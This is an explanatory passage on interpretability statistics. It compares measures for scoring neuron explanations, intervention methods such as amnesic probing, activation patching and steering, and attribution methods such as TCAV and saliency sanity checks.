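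The results differed again when people judged the units. Volunteers looked at images generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible and said whether the images had an object in common. In the two hidden layers tested, fewer than 5% of units had images in which at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object. In one of those layers, the object they named never matched the class with the highest mean activation.

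Network Dissection (2017) uses intersection over union on pixels. It compares the region of an image where a unit is active with the region people have labelled with the concept, and counts the unit as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04. Gale and colleagues examined the units with the highest scores for buses in three networks, and none reached a precision of 0.75. Some disagreement was likely, because the two methods used different images and locating a concept's pixels is a different task from picking out the photographs that contain it.

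### Scoring a written explanation

AlexNet's photographs came with class labels, but nobody has labelled a large body of text for every concept a neuron might track. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to supply both the concept and the labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 explains each neuron and then makes predictions from the explanation, much as in the study by Heap and colleagues. Here, though, the simulator (the copy of GPT-4 that makes the predictions) estimates how strongly the neuron activates at each token (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability* course notes). The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

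The alternative to correlation was variance explained, which the published code also calculates. Like held-out R² for probes, it penalises predictions on the wrong scale, even if they correlate perfectly with the activations. The explanation gives the simulator no information about how large the neuron's activations are, so correlation suits a claim about which tokens activate the neuron. A researcher who wants to put the predictions back into the network needs the right scale. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) had to fit a slope and an offset before they could do this with image classifiers in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*.

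Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, although the vast majority scored poorly. These scores depend heavily on the choice of texts. Neurons activate rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations. They therefore also reported scores on a "top-and-random" sample, which combines the texts that activate the neuron most with random texts.

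A sample of top-activating texts and a few random ones can fail to show that an explanation is too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The broad explanation fits every top-activating text, and a few random texts probably won't include "stop" in other contexts, where the feature is inactive.

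*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the 0.6% of explanations that GPT-4's own scoring rated best. When one of these explanations implied that its neuron would activate on a text, the neuron did so only 64% of the time.

### Removing and adding labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) propose a way to test the measures. Their framework, NeuronEval, reduces 19 existing methods to a common form, in which a measure computes a score from two lists. One list contains the unit's activation on each input, and the other contains the degree to which the concept is present in each input.

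The example starts with six images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, in that order. A "pets" neuron activates on the first three.

| Proposed concept | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity. AUC and AUPRC can also be computed in either direction. What Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC" is the usual AUC, in which the unit's activation predicts the concept. The tables here use the usual names, with the direction given where it matters.

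The missing-labels test generalises the "dog" mistake by removing the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it. The extra-labels test generalises the "animal" mistake by adding the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. A good measure should fall in both tests. The table shows how each measure changes when 100 of 100,000 texts contain a concept and a unit has an activation of 1 on exactly those texts and 0 on the rest. Every measure is 1 before the labels are changed.

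| Measure | Half of the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| r | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUC, unit predicts concept | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| AUC, concept predicts activity | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.999 | 1 |

The usual AUC barely changes when labels are missing, because the concept is rare. After half of the labels are removed, the unit is active on only 50 of the 99,950 texts without a label. If the base rate were 50% instead of 0.1%, the AUC would fall to 0.83. The class selectivity index, which Oikarinen and colleagues did not test, barely changes with either missing or extra labels. Doubling the labels halves the unit's average activation on labelled texts, but its average on the others is still zero, so the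 index stays at 1.

### Results on real units

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on eight sets of units from image classifiers and GPT-2, and on simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if its share exceeded 90% on every test. Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (with the concept predicting activity), F1 and intersection over union.

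They also tried the measures on units with known concepts, such as the output neuron that an image classifier uses for "lighthouse". They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept, then used AUPRC to measure how well the scores ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. This second-level AUPRC is 1 for perfect ordering and about 0 for random guessing. The last column of the table gives its average over ten settings, beside the results for real units on the two tests.

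| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (r) | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC, concept predicts activity | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, concept predicts activity | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AUC, unit predicts concept | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
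| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| AUPRC, unit predicts concept | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Correlation passes on ordinary samples and fails on top-and-random ones, which fits the "stop" example. It isn't always reliable even on ordinary samples. For linear probes trained to detect bird features such as wing colour, it scored only 0.47 on known concepts, though that was the best score of any measure.

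The usual AUPRC failed only on simulated concepts present in half of the inputs. Doubling the positive labels for those concepts marks nearly every input as positive, so precision is close to 1 at any threshold. AUPRC probably scored low on known concepts for a related reason. A useless unit's AUPRC equals the concept's base rate, so common concepts such as "animal" have a higher baseline than rare ones.

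Cosine similarity passed both tests, but adding 1 to every activation of one model's concept neurons lowered its score on known concepts from 0.90 to 0.04. The shift made each unit look most similar to concepts that are nearly always present. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting the means, so it doesn't have this problem.

### When to use Spearman's correlation

Spearman's result is surprising because analysts often choose this correlation as a safe default for skewed data. Pearson's r can depend heavily on one extreme value. If the highest activation in the ten-text example rose from 10 to 1,000, r would fall from 0.68 to 0.41, although the unit would be responding even more strongly to a dog. Spearman's correlation would stay at 0.76. Oikarinen and colleagues list two Anthropic studies of sparse autoencoders that use Spearman's correlation, both with top-and-random samples.

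Rare concepts cause trouble because most of the ranks belong to inputs that have nothing to do with the concept. If a unit's activations are all different and tied labels share their average rank, then

Spearman's correlation = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUC − 1)

where p is the base rate. A unit that ranked every text with the concept above every text without it would reach 0.87 at a base rate of 50%, but only 0.055 at 0.1%. The order of the other 99.9% of texts is irrelevant to the concept but makes up nearly all of the variation in ranks.

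That alone can't explain a score of 0.09 on known concepts. In one setting, each of the 1,000 concepts had a base rate of about 0.1%, so by the formula, Spearman's correlation should order the pairings almost exactly as the usual AUC does. But AUC scored 0.94 there and Spearman's correlation scored 0.002. Oikarinen and colleagues define ranks as running from 1 (smallest value) to n (largest) and don't mention averaging ties. If their code gave tied labels different ranks, it put the images without the concept in an arbitrary order, which would explain the gap. The 0.09 is therefore weak evidence against Spearman's correlation with averaged ties.

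Even with averaged ties, Spearman's correlation is a poor choice for comparing rare concepts with different base rates when a unit's activations vary continuously. It works better when the concept is common or comes in degrees, such as a star rating, and the claim is that the unit's activation rises with the concept over its whole range. On the two sets of bird units, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of images, the correlation fell for all units in the missing-labels test and for about 90% in the extra-labels test. For a feature that is exactly zero on most texts, averaging ties gives all those texts the same rank, so the correlation can approach 1 however rare the concept is.

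### Limits of the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary for a reliable measure but not sufficient. Failing them is also weaker evidence against a measure than it may seem, because whether AUC fails depends on the cut-off of 0.001. For one image classifier, AUC with the concept predicting activity fell by at least that much for 29% of units when they added labels. With a cut-off of 0.0001, the share was 85%. AUC usually falls, as it should, but by so little that sampling error could easily hide the change.

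Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random extra labels with a real broader category. They call the results "essentially identical", which is true of the measures that passed, but the same version of AUC detected the error for 52% of units instead of 17%. A broader category can cover many more inputs than a doubled label does, which makes the mistake easier to detect.

Insensitivity to missing labels can be useful. For example, some researchers generate pictures of dogs, label those as positive and treat an existing dataset as negative, although it contains dogs too. Responding to the unlabelled dogs lowers a unit's precision but hardly affects its recall or the usual AUC. The results on known concepts come mostly from output neurons, which training pushes towards a single concept, so hidden units may behave differently.

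One unit in the image classifier ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. No single concept describes it, so Oikarinen and Weng explain units as weighted sums of concepts and score each sum by its correlation with the unit's activation. They also measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image when a unit was removed. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. A score based on the top images alone can therefore miss most of what a unit does.

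### Sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to get units that each have one meaning. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the resulting features are much easier to interpret than neurons, even when the comparison includes only the most active neurons. But Heap and colleagues showed with random networks that a good explanation score doesn't prove that the network learned the concept.

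The choice of measure also matters more for these features, because many activate on very few tokens. To keep costs down, EleutherAI asks a language model whether a whole passage activates the feature, instead of having it predict the activation at every token. This method suits claims about which passages activate the feature, but it can't show whether the explanation picks out the right word or predicts how strongly the feature activates.

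Correlation over all inputs is the natural choice, but labelling enough of them is expensive. Sampling strongly activating inputs more often doesn't bias the estimate if the calculation gives those inputs correspondingly less weight. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) uses this method, called importance sampling, to have people score explanations of neurons. With three raters and 180 inputs for each neuron, at about $2.20 per explanation, the expected error in the correlation was still 20–25%. At that budget, small differences in correlation between two neurons, or between two explanations of the same neuron, mean very little.

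## Intervention experiments, which change the activations

A network can hold information that its task gives it no reason to use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. Comparison networks trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. A probe then predicted the tense of other sentences from the activations. For one type of network, it was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all four types of network tested, and for the grammatical number of the subject and the object as well as tense, making the property useless in training lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

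Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the same type of network started from random vectors, the tense probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, whether or not tense could help with the task. But pretrained vectors can't explain the result of a second experiment, in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. The network did the task perfectly. Although c was irrelevant to the task, a probe detected it with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer. Ordinary training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise a network for keeping irrelevant information.

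Even a very large correlation between a neuron and a concept doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation correlates at 0.95 with sentiment. If a researcher zeroes every weight connecting the neuron to later layers, the correlation is still 0.95, but the neuron can no longer affect the output. Any statistic calculated from the neuron's activations and the labels is the same for both networks, so it can't show which one uses the neuron. A correlation between the neuron and the output doesn't show that the model uses the neuron either, because the text influences both. To test functionality, the claim that later processing uses the information, the researcher has to change the activation and measure the effect.

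### Three ways to express an effect

Suppose the output of interest is the log-odds of "is" against "are" as the next word. It is −3 after "The keys" and +4 after "The key". A researcher changes the activation for "The keys" along a direction that seems to stand for grammatical number, and the log-odds rise to 1.2. The simplest effect size is the raw change:

raw change = output after the intervention − output before it

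Here it is 4.2. The share of the full effect compares this with the change from replacing the whole input:

share of full effect = raw change / (output for the other input − output before)

This gives 4.2 / 7, or 0.60. The share has no units, so it is easier to compare between models, but it becomes unstable when the two inputs have nearly the same output.

Almost any large change to an activation affects the output somehow, so the researcher also needs a baseline from random directions:

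change relative to random = raw change − average raw change for random directions of equal size

If random changes of the same length raise the log-odds by 0.2 on average, subtracting that from 4.2 gives 4.0. For log-odds, this average is usually close to zero, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and their effects tend to cancel. The researcher should therefore also report the typical absolute change from random directions, which shows how unusual 4.2 is.

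### Removing a concept's direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties when it predicts words. To remove a single direction w of length 1 from an activation h, one subtracts the projection:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Removing the directions one probe uses may leave the property detectable along others. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what was left until a new classifier did not do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions.

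The table shows the results for words that BERT could see in the input. Before any removal, it predicted 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal | Raw drop | Drop beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 87.1 | 5.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 81.8 | 44.2 |
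| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Probes found phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but removing the directions that encode them did not hurt word prediction. Removing dependency labels caused the largest raw drop in accuracy, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that these labels matter for word prediction. However, this removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly everything in them, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, accuracy fell to 4.67% in both cases. By the study's own rule, if random removal has a similar effect, there is no evidence that the model uses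 the property.

The choice of effect size also affects the study's best-known conclusion, that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the raw drop is −0.09, but it rises to 0.58 when the drop from random removal is subtracted. With six properties, neither correlation is significant, since it would have to reach about 0.89. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be decodable without being used, although removing them had a small effect on hidden words, with drops 0.6 and 1.1 points larger than those from random removal.

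Removing a property can also remove whatever correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the altered model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so the directions removed for dependencies had also contained other information.

Removing fewer directions reduces this problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the iterative method with two alternatives that need to remove only one direction for a binary concept. Mean projection removes the differences between the class averages, and LEACE removes everything a linear classifier could use while changing the activations as little as possible. Removing random directions did more harm than the iterative method in two of three cases, but never more than mean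 projection or LEACE.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Removal tests whether the model needs the information. Swapping, also called activation patching, tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, explains. The researcher runs the model on input A, saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes input B. To swap only the value along a direction v of length 1, one adds the difference between the two projections:

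patched activation of B = activation of B + (v · activation of A − v · activation of B) v

The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the model might implement, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb that matches". She swaps the subject's number in the algorithm and the corresponding part of the activation in the model, then counts how often the two outputs agree:

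interchange-intervention accuracy = pairs where the outputs agree / all pairs tested

In the example with the keys, the log-odds rose to 1.2, so the model now gives "is" the higher probability and the pair counts as a success. If they had risen only to −0.2, the pair would count as a failure, even though the swap would still have recovered 40% of the full effect. The accuracy therefore suits a claim that the model follows a particular algorithm, while the share of the effect recovered suits a claim that a direction carries part of the effect.

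Interchange-intervention accuracy also needs a baseline. If the subjects of A and B have the same number in half of the pairs, and the model normally picks the right verb, an intervention that does nothing scores 50%. The simplest fix is to report the score only for pairs where the swap should change the answer.

### Adding a direction

In a steering experiment, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs. The natural effect size is the output change per unit of added norm, where the norm is the length of the added vector:

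steering effect = (output after − output before) / length of the added vector

Activations are much longer in some models than in others, so researchers often express the length of the added vector as a share of the activation's length. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) scales its vector to 5% of the mean activation norm, then multiplies it by a coefficient between −5 and 5. In Qwen2-7B, the outcome differed by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes along the learned direction, or about 1.8 points per 10% of the norm if the effect is linear. Random and orthogonal directions had no significant effect.

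Even relative length isn't always comparable between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set the reference dose at 10% of the activation's length for Llama and Qwen models but at only 1% for Gemma, whose activations are far longer. They then compared directions at an equal side effect instead of equal length:

side effect = average over neutral sentences of KL(predictions before ‖ predictions after)

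The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the intervention leaves the next-word probabilities unchanged. Holding it constant across directions prevents one from scoring well merely because it changes those probabilities more.

In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among the wrong answers that a model had given inconsistently, the share that turned into "I don't know" or similar rose by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Subtracting these leaves 37, 21 and 17 points. Ratios would again mislead, because Gemma would have the largest, at about 18, although its increase was the smallest.

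### Decodability and steering for the same concepts

Probe directions often steer a model as intended. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested 32 combinations of model and concept and had an external judge compare responses steered along the probe's direction. The judge picked the intended response in 63–97% of comparisons, with a median of 82%, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence that the directions have an effect, but it doesn't show that better probes have larger effects.

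Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering directly, using a series of directions in each of three models. The series began with the difference between the class averages (the mean difference), and later directions increasingly corrected for variation within each class, which helps a probe separate the classes. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean differences. For truthfulness, however, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99–1.11 times the effect). Directions between the two steered sentiment 27–56% better than the mean difference, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

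A probe that reads a concept perfectly can still steer badly. Suppose one neuron equals the concept plus noise, and another contains only a tenth of the same noise. The first neuron minus ten times the second gives the concept exactly. But a step of length 1 along this probe's direction mostly changes the second neuron and moves the first by only 0.1. If later layers read only the first neuron, this step has a tenth of the effect of an equally long step along the mean difference, which lies entirely along the first neuron.

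Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found a similar gap for 50 concepts in four models. They used a linear approximation to calculate how strongly the output responds to a small step in each direction. The response was 38% greater along probe directions than along random ones, and 90% greater along mean differences. Because a random step changes the output almost three quarters as much as a step along a probe, the total change in the output is weak evidence that the model uses a concept. Researchers should measure outputs connected with the concept, such as the probability of related words.

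They then restricted the probes to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive. Median accuracy at detecting the concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. Steering can therefore improve substantially even when probe accuracy falls by about three points.

Some parts of a probe's direction affect the model's output more than others. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that contributed to both the probe and the model's True/False answer flipped 13–27% of answers. Removing an equal number that contributed only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Part of this gap arises because the method selected the shared features for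 their estimated influence on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Removing probe-only features still flipped far more answers than removing random ones, so they also have some effect on the model's answers.

Steering can also fail to change any answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model in which a linear probe could perfectly identify whether a statement was true. Adding the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, which limits the effect to 0.3 percentage points at each dose tested. However, a count of answers can miss a change that is too small to alter the answer. If steering had raised the log-odds of the truthful answer from −9 to −5, the count would still be zero.

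### Backup pathways

Redundancy can also produce a null result. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing, although the model uses both. Networks contain many such redundant pathways, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases where later components compensated for a removed one. A small effect of removal is therefore evidence that the model doesn't need this copy of the information, but not that it never uses it.

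Researchers can answer part of this objection by removing all known copies at once, or by adding the concept to inputs that lack it. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, switching one on produces it even though switching one off doesn't prevent it. Intervening late in the network also leaves less room for compensation. Elazar and colleagues intervened so late that only the word-prediction step remained. Removing phrase boundaries had no effect, which is fairly good evidence that this step doesn't use them, but BERT may have used them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

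Compensation makes positive effects smaller, so it usually isn't a reason to doubt them. It is more likely to have made the drop of 27.7 points for coarse parts of speech an underestimate than an overestimate.

### Dormant routes

Positive effects can mislead in other ways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping activations along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their construction combines two perpendicular directions:

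v = (disconnected direction + dormant direction) / √2

The disconnected direction differs between the inputs but does not affect later layers. The dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value for both inputs. Suppose the disconnected value is 5 for "The key" and −5 for "The keys", and the dormant value is 0 for both. Swapping along v adds 5 to both values for "The keys". The dormant value is now 5, which neither input produces, and the verb may change. Swapping the entire activation would have no effect on the verb, because the dormant value would stay at 0.

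Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used an optimisation method to pick the direction for its effect on the output, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They think it unlikely that the layer really contains two representations whose effects normally cancel out, because their results suggest that similar directions exist in nearly every such layer between components that pass on a feature. They don't reject swapping altogether, since they found a direction elsewhere for the same task and could confirm its role with further experiments. They also argue that the main stream of activations passed from layer to layer is less prone to the illusion.

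Their formula suggests intervening along the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. A dormant direction has the same average value in both groups, so it contributes nothing to this difference. Mean differences estimated from enough data are therefore largely safe from this illusion. Directions chosen for their effect on the output remain vulnerable, as do probes, which may give weight to a dormant direction to cancel noise. The precaution works only if the dose stays within the natural gap between the two groups, since a much larger push could take the activation into a range that the model never normally uses. The researcher should also swap the whole activation at the same place. If that has no effect but swapping one direction does, the direction's effect probably comes from a dormant route.

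Steering results only partly meet these conditions. The increases of 17–37 points in "unknown" answers came from mean differences and are well above the random baseline. They are therefore good evidence that the directions can control the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model relies on those directions without intervention.

### Alignment maps that are too flexible

A single direction is a very simple guess about where a network stores an algorithm's variable. Researchers can instead train an alignment map, which converts the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them and converts the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions it can align any network with any algorithm. In the paper's experiments on the same task of choosing between two names,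 nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also aligned the smallest trained models with an algorithm for the task, which those models can't do.

As with probes on untrained networks, activations computed with random weights still carry information about the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by working out the variable's value and then writing back whatever activation leads to the desired answer.

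Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if the map has to be linear, but this restriction would miss concepts that a network stores nonlinearly. The restriction also doesn't rule out dormant routes, which need only a single direction. A high interchange-intervention accuracy is good evidence that the network uses the concept only if the map is linear or otherwise tightly restricted, the same kind of map does much worse on a randomised network, and swapping the whole activation has the expected effect. The gap in accuracy between the trained and randomised networks is more informative than the accuracy alone, because the gap is zero for an unrestricted map that scores 100% on both.

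## Feature attribution as evidence about concepts

Testing every feature of a sparse autoencoder by intervention takes at least one extra run of the model per feature. With 32,768 features, that is tens of thousands of runs for a single text. Feature attribution estimates all these effects at once, usually from gradients. It assigns each input feature or internal unit a share of one output, such as the log-odds of "wonderful" against "awful" as the next word. The simplest version multiplies two numbers:

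attribution = (activation − baseline) × slope of the output with respect to the activation

The baseline is the unit's value for a reference input, such as a blank image or an average text. A unit with an activation of 3, a baseline of 1 and a slope of 2 has an attribution of (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. The slope may change between 1 and 3, so the Integrated Gradients method averages it along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input. The SHAP method adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

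Attributions are evidence about which units an output depends on, but not about whether those units encode a concept. If a unit accounts for 4 of the 10 points by which the log-odds exceed their baseline, the researcher still has to find out whether the unit tracks sentiment or exclamation marks. Attributions to input words are even weaker evidence of representation. A language model's output may depend mostly on the word "wonderful", but so could the output of a classifier that adds up a fixed score for each word and has no internal units.

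### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a concept instead of a unit. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), can estimate, for example, whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras. The researcher trains a linear probe to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The concept vector v has length 1 and points from the random side of the probe's boundary to the striped side. For each zebra image, the researcher then calculates a directional derivative:

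S = v · (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activation)

This is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves a tiny distance along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which it is positive:

TCAV score = zebra images with S > 0 / all zebra images

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) uses the probe's accuracy to judge whether the network encodes stripes, and the directional derivatives to judge whether the network's prediction uses them. Both judgements depend on the probe's vector representing the right concept. That is doubtful, because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a probe trained without any pictures of horses can detect horses almost as well as an ordinary probe.

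The TCAV score also ignores the size of the derivatives, as Kim and colleagues point out. The table shows three invented concepts tested on ten zebra images.

| Concept | Directional derivatives | TCAV score | Mean derivative | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.01 on all ten | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Savannah | 4 on six, −1 on four | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| Water | 5 on one, −0.01 on nine | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

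Stripes have the highest TCAV score but the smallest average effect. The score measures how often a step towards the concept raises the output. It isn't a share of variance, so the scores for different concepts can total more than 1. The three here add up to 1.7, and a hundred unrelated concepts could all score 1. A score of 0 can mean either that the concept has no effect or that it always lowers the output.

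The mean derivative is closer to an effect size, but it is a rate per unit of distance. Multiplying it by the usual distance along v between images with and without the concept gives an estimate of the concept's effect in units of the output. If that distance is 0.1, savannah raises the zebra score by only about 0.2.

Counting signs also makes the score unstable for concepts that have almost no effect. Schnoor and colleagues show that more training images make the concept vector more stable, but the estimate of a derivative whose true value is zero can still be positive or negative. Instead of counting signs, they average Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets its steepness. The last column of the table uses α = 1. With α = 100, stripes would score 0.84, so smoothed scores are comparable only at the same α and on the same scale. One of their recommended settings makes the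 result a probability that the true derivative is positive. That helps decide whether the sign is reliable, but with enough data a tiny effect can still score close to 1.

### What a random vector scores

A TCAV score needs a null baseline because almost any direction has some effect on the output. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every image, so a meaningless vector scores either 0 or 1. The same can happen in a deep network if the gradient changes little across images of the class being tested.

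To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the concept vector, typically 500 times, against different batches of random images. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the dots concept had a high score for zebras but failed this test. More recent work often uses fewer vectors; *E-TCAV* (2026), for example, uses 30 per concept.

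The p-value depends on the number of runs, which the researcher can choose freely. Retraining also changes only the random images and keeps the same concept examples. Suppose the "concept" is a set of arbitrary photographs whose average lies one standard error above the overall average along the gradient. In a linear model, with v as the difference between group means and random batches of the same size, about 84% of runs would score 1. With 500 runs, this meaningless concept would easily pass the significance test. A stricter baseline replaces the concept images with random ones too, and compares the real concept's score with the scores of many such random sets.

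Kim and colleagues also tested the method in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how far it relied on the picture. TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers followed this accuracy closely, which is encouraging, though four networks are a small sample. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which display the attribution of each pixel. Participants correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

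### Saliency maps of random networks

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on anything the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, also highlights the outline of a bird. They randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and correlated each new map with the original. They also compared maps from networks trained on real labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

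Plain gradients and GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

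Adebayo and colleagues trace this split to the input, which is a factor in both maps. Suppose half of an image is black (value 0) and the other half is white (value 1). Multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps that are both zero on the black half. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.86 for absolute values and 0 for signed values. The null baseline for the unsigned correlation on this image is therefore 0.86, and a researcher who expected 0 would wrongly conclude that the maps do not depend on the weights.

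*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to ranking attribution methods by how much their maps change after randomisation. Maps of pure noise would rank highest, because they have nothing in common before and after randomisation. In the paper's experiments, Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the randomisation test, predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did.

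They also argue that an accurate attribution map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever weights the upper layers have. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer left the scores for 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores.

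These objections apply mainly to partial randomisation and to rankings. A map that stays the same when every weight is random can't be evidence of what the network learned, even if it predicts the effects of blurring, which it may do only because edges matter to most image classifiers. Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence for a method, since noise passes too. The choice of statistic still affects the result in newer work. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson's correlation when the classification layer was randomised.

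### Attributed and measured effects

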